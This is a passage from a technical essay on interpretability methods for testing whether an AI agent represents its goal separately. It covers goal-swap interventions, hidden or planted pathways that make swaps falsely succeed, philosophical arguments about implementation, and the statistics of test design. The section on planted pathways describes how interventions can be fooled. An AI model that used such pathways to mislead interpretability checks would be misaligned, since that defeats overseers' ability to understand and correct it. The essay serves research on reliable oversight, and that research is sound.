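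The one exception to the low rates came from a restricted form of DAS, which is not allowed to use the directions most likely to hold the real signal. In unmodified Qwen, with only a few directions excluded, about 30% of the method's successes on the verb task depended on neurons outside their ranges. In Pythia-6.9B, with one main component excluded, none of its 2,232 successes did. The Qwen cases may be natural hidden pathways, but nobody can confirm this without knowing the model's real mechanism.

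### Checking a swap on an unseen combination

The simplest remedy is a natural run on the unseen combination, which can't be off-manifold. If the natural run succeeds and the swapped run fails, the researcher has to look inside the network to decide whether the proposed split is wrong or the swap caused the failure.

Researchers can compare the swapped state with the state from a natural run, in which the network processes a real input with the combination of values that the swap should produce. If the two states are identical, the off-manifold objection no longer applies, because the rest of the network will do the same thing from both. Grant and colleagues built such comparisons into one of their experiments by generating a matching real input for each swap.

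Requiring the swapped state to equal the natural one exactly is too strict, since harmless differences are common. In the small network, a natural run on the input 5 gives the state (5, 0, 5), while the faithful swap gives (1, 0, 5). These differ only in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output. It makes sense to compare the states again a few layers later, where differences that don't affect the output should have faded and a hidden pathway may have become visible.

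The comparison can also mislead when the natural run fails. If the agent sets the wrong goal in maze 1 out of habit, a swap that inserts the right goal should produce a different state from the one in the natural run. That mismatch isn't evidence against the split, and the researcher has no good example of what the state should be.

Checks based on typical distances are easier to run but weaker. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a swapped state when its Mahalanobis distance from the natural states exceeds 2. It then labels the swap harmful if the effect on the output is at least a tenth of the original difference. A successful goal swap has a large effect by design, so this kind of rule would label any faithful swap harmful if it was far from the natural states. It would also miss a false success close to them.

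*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) copied activations at one position in the text and, as a control, separately at the next. Both changes moved the network's state about equally far, but the first restored 24.3% of the model's original confidence and the second restored none. General disruption can't explain the difference, although a hidden pathway that responds only to the first position still could. A researcher testing a goal swap could add a similar control by copying activations that move the network's state equally far but should leave the goal unchanged.

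Clamping can give the wrong result on an unseen combination if the researcher records each neuron's natural range only on seen ones. A neuron that the agent uses for the ball in maze 1 may then look like a hidden pathway, and clamping it to that range would make a real success look like a false one. The reference runs should therefore include successful natural runs on the unseen combination, if there are any.

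A researcher can also try to prevent the problem by penalising unnatural states while fitting the alignment map. Grant and colleagues did this by pulling each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. On an artificial task with a two-by-five grid of values, this reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering IIA. Maps fitted this way also did better on groups of values that the researchers had left out. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

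Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in the later layers, and tested this only on GPT-2. On the gender task, for the three kinds of planted pathway that push neurons out of range, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not redirect the search to the right mechanism when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal. Successes became rarer, and at least 92% of those that remained still depended on the planted pathways.

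For goal swaps, a penalty also conflicts with holding out some combinations for the final test. If the reference states come only from seen combinations, the penalty may steer the map away from the states that unseen combinations require. If they include states from natural runs on an unseen combination, such as the ball in maze 1, the map is trained on information about that combination before the test. The researcher can avoid this by applying the penalty only to swaps that produce seen combinations, freezing the map, and then using natural runs on unseen combinations only to check the swapped states.

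## How far beyond the training combinations should the requirement reach?

Before saying that a network has a separate goal, a researcher should check at least some unseen pairings of familiar goals and familiar environments. Tests that go further support stronger claims, but their failures are harder to interpret. If the tests stop at the seen combinations, even a lookup table can pass. There is something to say for each of these five requirements:

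| Requirement | In the four-by-four example |
|---|---|
| Seen combinations only | 8 combinations |
| The full grid of familiar goals and environments | 16 combinations |
| New goals or environments as well | No fixed number |
| Every combination of internal values | Infinitely many, most of which no run produces |
| A restricted alignment map instead | Still 8, but only with linear maps, for example |

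Philosophers had much the same argument in the 1980s and 1990s, about what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

### Does a rock run every program?

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton. This is a simple abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state after each one. As Chalmers (1996) explains in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, the argument goes like this:

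1. Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.
2. Divide the time into seven one-minute stages, and call the rock's physical states in those stages s₁ to s₇.
3. Take a machine that alternates between A and B, so that it goes through ABABABA.
4. Let A stand for "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B for "s₂, s₄ or s₆". Under this mapping, the rock goes through ABABABA too.

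The recipe works for any other machine without inputs. For machines with inputs and outputs, Putnam made the weaker claim that any object that gives the right output for each input implements the machine, whatever happens inside it.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. Some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, so on the textbook definition of computation the wall is running WordStar. By the same definition, a big enough wall runs every program, including any that a brain runs.

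Both arguments depend on choosing the mapping after the fact. A researcher who fits an unrestricted alignment map to a known set of swaps has the same freedom, which is why Sutter and colleagues could prove that almost any network implements any algorithm for its task.

### Transitions that never happen

Chalmers objects that the rock only happened to go through the right sequence. An object that runs the machine has to go from A to B however it came to be in A, and slightly different weather might have sent the rock from A to some other state. If the machine's rules also include "C leads to D", some physical state of the object must stand for C, and the object would have to go from that state to D, even if it never enters C.

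This isn't enough to defeat the argument, because Chalmers shows how to repair it. He adds a clock that reliably ticks through a sequence and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. The actual run uses the first dial position, and the other positions supply sequences for the states that never came up. Any object with a clock and a dial then implements every machine that takes no inputs.

Inputs make this only slightly harder. An object with a dial and a record of its inputs implements every machine that has the same input-output behaviour as the object. For example, a device that outputs zero for every input would, if it had a dial and a record of its inputs, also implement a machine that checks whether each input is prime and then outputs zero either way.

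Chalmers concludes that these machines are too simple because their states have no parts. He replaces them with combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of parts. Each part has its own region of the physical object, and the object must make the right transition from every combination of values, including those that never occur.

In the maze example, the table agent has separate labels for the object and the maze, along with eight stored moves. It makes the right move for the combinations it practised, but Chalmers's standard requires the right move for all sixteen, so the agent doesn't implement the planner. Redescribing its label for the ball won't help, because the same label appears in all four mazes and the new description would have to fit every one.

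Chalmers admits that some false implementations survive. Suppose every part of an object records the object's entire previous state, so that (a, b, c) becomes (abc, abc, abc). Each part then identifies the whole history, and a mapping can make it stand for whatever the machine requires. Chalmers thinks no such object could exist for long, because it triples in size at every step and would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps.

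That argument is good for brains but much less reassuring for goal swaps. The diagram goes from goal and maze to action in only a few steps, so the object can hardly grow. Each part of a network may well have room to store a full description of a small maze and a goal.

The rule about separate regions is also a problem because, as Chalmers notes, a computer with virtual memory moves its variables from place to place while running the same program. The two-neuron network from the first section, which needed a rotation of 20 degrees, would also break the rule, even though it keeps its two inputs apart. An alignment map relaxes the rule to allow cases like this network. But if nothing limits the map, anyone can define the parts as they like, and the requirement is no stricter than the one for machines without parts.

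Searle had already accepted that a definition based on causal relations could probably deal with the wall example. He thought the deeper problem was that a physical state is computational only relative to someone who assigns it a role. Chalmers agrees that an observer can choose which program to look for, but holds that whether the object makes the right transitions is then an objective question. Chalmers's view seems right for goal swaps, as long as the researcher fixes the mapping before checking the transitions.

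A system might also implement several complex automata at once, as Shagrir argues. Chalmers accepts this and compares it to a computer running two programs. An agent that passes as a planner may therefore fit some other diagram equally well.

### Does a true description explain anything?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that even a very permissive mapping can count as implementation, but they don't think it explains much. They compare two circuits that judge whether two pairs are alike, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The straightforward circuit compares the items in the first pair, compares those in the second, and checks whether the results agree. The odd circuit also compares the items in the first pair, but it works out the final answer directly from all four items and outputs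 that answer, without ever comparing the second pair separately.

A translation can nevertheless turn the odd circuit into the straightforward one, because the two values it stores are enough to recover the missing comparison. If the first pair is equal and the final answer is "yes", the second pair must be equal too, and similar reasoning covers the other cases. But intervening is awkward, because to make the circuit act as though the first pair were equal, an experimenter has to set the first comparison and also rewire the final answer so that it depends only on the second pair.

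Geiger and colleagues are inclined to count this as implementation because an experimenter who has the translation knows exactly how to control the circuit. But a good explanation of an ability should also help predict what happens on untried inputs. They imagine a child who succeeds at the task with shapes and faces. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, whatever she used to compare the faces represented sameness only within a limited domain.

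Egan (2012) similarly argues that deviant mappings don't make computational explanation trivial, though seeing why requires looking at how a system uses the computation. The best reason to test an agent on unseen combinations is that people want to know its goal mainly so that they can predict or change what it does next, and a map that only redescribes known behaviour helps with neither. But Geiger and colleagues don't specify how far beyond the training combinations the predictions have to reach.

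### Claiming less

A researcher could test only the seen combinations and limit the claim to them. Earlier work has also tied claims to a stated range, such as the chosen dataset in *Arithmetic in the Wild* or the groups of inputs that Li and colleagues identified. Even Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more one could demand of a causal explanation of one precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time.

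The requirement might not need to reach beyond the training combinations for a warehouse robot that only ever does eight jobs, all of them practised in training. If copying one part of the robot's internal state reliably switches it from one job to another, an engineer can use that without knowing what the robot would do elsewhere.

Calling that part a goal is a problem because the table agent with two labels has a similar part. "A switch between trained behaviours" would describe both accurately. It is also fair to test an agent in situations where its training never settled the right action. A robot that fails the test may be excellent at its eight jobs, but it hasn't shown that it has the structure in the diagram.

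### Filling in the grid

The diagram supports requiring the full grid. If the goal and the world model reach the planner as separate variables, and each can take any of its familiar values, then all sixteen combinations are possible inputs to the planner. Leaving out eight of them tests a weaker hypothesis. With four goals and four mazes, the full grid is also roughly what Chalmers requires. Because both halves of each pairing are familiar, failures are easier to interpret than they would be with new objects or mazes. AnyGoal keeps every factor familiar for the same reason.

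Some combinations in the grid may make no sense, though. For example, the agent can't fetch the lamp in a maze without a lamp. The researcher has to exclude such combinations before seeing any results, because afterwards it would be tempting to exclude the ones where the agent failed.

The more serious objection is that an agent could keep its goal separate and still fail on some combinations of goal and environment, as the AnyGoal systems did on many new ones. The requirement should therefore be that swaps work across the combinations where the agent is competent. The researcher should also report how many combinations that includes, because an agent competent on only two of the eight unseen combinations has had very little chance to fail the swap test.

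Passing on the full grid doesn't establish that the agent plans, since a table with all sixteen moves would pass too. The argument for extending the requirement beyond the grid starts here.

### New goals and new surroundings

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) defines a search process as something that accepts a goal from "a fairly broad range" and returns a plan that achieves it. The search must also be nearly isolated from the rest of the system, so that apart from random noise, only the goal goes in and only the plan comes out. Wentworth's problem is to prove that any system which robustly steers distant parts of the world must contain such a search and a world model. Showing that the system behaves as if it had them does not solve the problem.

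Four objects cover only a narrow range. If the aim is to retarget an agent, the most useful goals may be ones it was never trained on, and a table with sixteen entries would not cover them. If an agent handled hundreds of new goals in new mazes, the table explanation would be very hard to believe.

But a swap could fail with a new goal or maze for several reasons. If the agent has never encountered an umbrella, it may have no internal state that stands for "fetch the umbrella", so there is nothing to copy. In a new maze, the agent may misperceive the walls. Even in agents that search, Wentworth expects the goal to contain pointers into the world model, which could make a swap fail. Suppose the agent stores "fetch the ball" as "fetch the third object on my list". The goal is a separate part of its state, but copying it into a maze where the third object is the lamp sends the agent to the lamp.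 This can also happen in familiar mazes, and it would limit what the researcher can do with the split.

Broad success would also leave it uncertain whether the agent stores a world model, W, the other half of the diagram. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes an agent that never settles on a world model. It repeatedly samples possible models, scores each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts its plan slightly in the direction favoured by the better ones. Given enough time, it should reach the same plan as an agent that forms a world model before planning. A researcher might be able to swap this agent's goal successfully in any maze even though its memory contains no stored W.

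The requirement could also extend a limited distance beyond familiar cases. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, work this out for maps between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. By "environment" they mean a probability distribution over the random influences on the two models, not a place. Earlier definitions required a map to be correct in one environment or in all of them. Felekis and colleagues choose a distance ε and look for the map T with the smallest worst-case error within that distance of the environment ρ̂ in their data:

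min_T  max_ρ error(T, ρ), where ρ is within ε of ρ̂

Setting ε to zero gives the single-environment requirement, and as ε grows the requirement approaches the one for all environments.

Guarding against larger changes, by raising ε, did not always make the map more accurate in their experiments. On noisy images of coloured digits, a map fitted with ε = 0 had an average error of about 22,200. At ε ≈ 62, the value their theory suggested, the error was 215, but at ε = 20 it was only 48. Guarding against very large changes evidently made the map less accurate on the changes that occurred. On data from battery manufacturing, the best setting gave an error of 268, against 320 for ε = 0, a small gain given standard deviations of over 140. In two linear simulations, the map fitted with ε = 0 was slightly better when there was no added noise.

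Felekis and colleagues assume that the researcher already knows both causal graphs and which interventions correspond, so their method doesn't transfer directly to a trained agent. A researcher could still use the idea of a stated distance, for example by including mazes that differ from a training maze by at most three walls and reporting both the worst and the average result among them.

### Values that no run produces

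Requiring correct behaviour for every internal value would be stricter still. This is appealing because a real mechanism shouldn't depend on how its inputs arose. If the planner reads two numbers as the goal, setting them freely would let a researcher give the agent goals that no source run supplies. Testing unusual values might also reveal a hidden pathway before it caused trouble.

However, most of these values, like the pair (40, −7) in the earlier example, have no agreed meaning. Chalmers's condition is weaker, since it covers only physical states that stand for something in the machine, and he leaves open an exception for extraordinary circumstances.

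One part of this requirement is still worth keeping. The agent may represent the ball slightly differently in each maze where it practised fetching it, and every version should work when the researcher copies it into maze 1. Checking this doesn't involve any invented numbers.

### Limiting the map instead

Since flexible maps cause the triviality, one could restrict the maps and keep the same combinations. Linear maps are the usual choice. If a linear readout can recover a variable, later layers can probably use it too, and neuroscientists often rely on the same assumption. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which anyone has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation. The restriction also requires no extra runs.

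Requiring a linear split would reject some genuine mechanisms. Small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols can store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a length. The same symbol in two positions then lies along a single line, so no linear map can give each position its own part of the representation. A goal could be stored this way, so an agent may have a separate goal even if a linear split fails.

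Some false splits also pass with linear maps, such as the spurious features that Sutter and colleagues constructed and the object label of the two-label table agent. Restricting the map and testing unseen combinations rule out different ways of passing without a planner, so neither can replace the other. Geiger and colleagues suspect that the right restriction depends on the kind of system and the task. If so, a researcher might reasonably start with linear maps and allow more flexible ones only when they also predict the held-out results.

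### Would a person pass?

A strict enough requirement would exclude every finite agent, including people. Someone who wants to get home and knows the city well may still fail after a flood, or when the only open route has more turns than they can remember. We wouldn't conclude that their wish to get home was mixed up with their knowledge of the streets. Chalmers raises a related point about a lookup table with an output for every sequence of inputs. A finite table fails on sequences it has no entry for, but he asks whether a person with a finite lifetime does any better.

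This is a good objection to requiring perfect success on every possible combination, but a much weaker one to a graded result with a stated range. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness, and a researcher can report its value for particular goals and mazes. For example, a finite agent could satisfy the claim that "the swap worked on 97% of the unseen pairings of these hundred goals and hundred mazes that the agent could already handle."

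The requirement may even need to tolerate some error. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that compares pairs correctly except for one unequal pair, which it treats as equal. A more complicated algorithm with that mistake built in would describe the network perfectly, but then the network could never misrepresent anything, because every mistake would be part of its algorithm. It can be more useful to say that the network compares pairs and sometimes gets one wrong. Similarly, an agent that confuses the ball with the lamp in one dim maze may still have a separate goal.

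However, a single score doesn't show how the failures are distributed. An agent that scores 97% might fail on every combination in three mazes out of a hundred, or on three scattered combinations out of every hundred. These two patterns have different causes and different consequences for anyone relying on the split. The acceptable failure rate also depends on the use. An engineer debugging a game could tolerate 5%, but that would be far too high for someone who plans to prevent dangerous behaviour by overwriting an agent's goal.

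### A test that researchers could run

Suppose a hundred mazes each contain the same hundred objects, and training pairs each object with only half of the mazes. That gives 10,000 combinations, of which 5,000 are unseen. The test could go like this:

1. Before training, choose the pairings to withhold. Write down the range of the claim, any exclusions and the pass mark.
2. Fit the alignment map on swaps that result in seen combinations, but keep some seen combinations out of the fitting. Choose the layer, the type of map, its size and the random seed at this stage, then freeze everything.
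3. Run the agent naturally on the combinations in the test, several times each if it sometimes acts at random.
4. Swap goals to produce those combinations, using sources from several mazes.
5. Also swap between runs that have the same goal in different mazes. The agent should carry on as before.
6. Repeat the fitting and the swaps on a network with the same architecture and random weights, to check whether the map alone can produce the right moves.

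The same-goal swaps check whether the copied part contains more than the goal. For example, the researcher can copy "key" from maze 7 into a run in maze 1 where the goal is already the key. If the agent then heads for the key's position in maze 7, the copied part included something about maze 7. A map that copies nothing would also pass this check, so the check is useful only alongside swaps that change the goal.

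Schiller proposes a similar condition in *The Swapping Constraint*, for the debate about whether rocks and walls compute. Someone could treat a bucket of water as a drinks machine by dropping in coins and reading some ripples as "not enough money" and others as "release a drink". Every ripple is different, so that person needs a long list of what each one means. Under Schiller's condition, two physical states count as the same computational state only if they could be swapped without changing the system's behaviour or rewriting the list. Swapping two states of the bucket would change the later ripples, and the list would no longer work. In a network that represents its goal separately from the map, the states for "key" from two mazes should be interchangeable while the map stays the same.

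The researcher should report each kind of combination separately:

| Kind of combination | What successful swaps would add |
|---|---|
| Seen, used to fit the map | The map fits its own training data |
| Seen, not used to fit the map | The map works on other combinations that the agent has practised |
| Unseen pairing of a familiar goal and maze | The agent can use the goal where it never practised it |
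| Familiar goal in a new maze | The agent's abilities extend to new surroundings |
| New goal in a familiar maze | The agent isn't limited to the goals from training |

Each row needs the agent's success rate in natural runs, its success rate after swaps, and the random network's rate. If swaps succeed on held-out seen combinations but fail on unseen ones, the map can't be the only cause of the failure.

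### How many swaps are enough?

Suppose the researcher draws 300 unseen combinations at random, makes one swap for each, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0099. The researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. With one failure, the limit would be about 1.6%.

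This calculation assumes that the swaps are independent, and swaps that share a cell of the grid are not. If the researcher instead draws ten combinations and makes 30 swaps for each, an agent that can do a task at all may well pass all 30. In the worst case there are only ten independent results, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. Statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent results as

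n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the total number of swaps, m is the number per cell, and r is how strongly results in the same cell agree, from 0 to 1. With n = 300, m = 30 and r = 0.5, this comes to about 19, and the limit is roughly 14%. If there are no failures, the data can't reveal r, so it is safer to count cells than swaps.

Different cells can also fail together, since an agent that misperceives one maze may fail with every goal there. Testing every maze deals with this if the claim covers only these hundred mazes. If the claim extends to other mazes of the same kind, the evidence is limited by the number of mazes tested. Even if the agent never fails in any of the hundred, the failure rate across such mazes could still be as high as about 3%.

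The researcher also has to fix the sample size in advance. A researcher who keeps adding swaps until the score looks good can't use the 1% limit. Asiaee's proposed methods for evaluating causal claims remain valid whenever the researcher stops.

All 300 swaps come from one trained network. Another network with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights might store its goal differently. A claim about the training method therefore requires testing several networks, and each one counts as a single result. If five networks all pass, the method could still produce failing networks up to 45% of the time.
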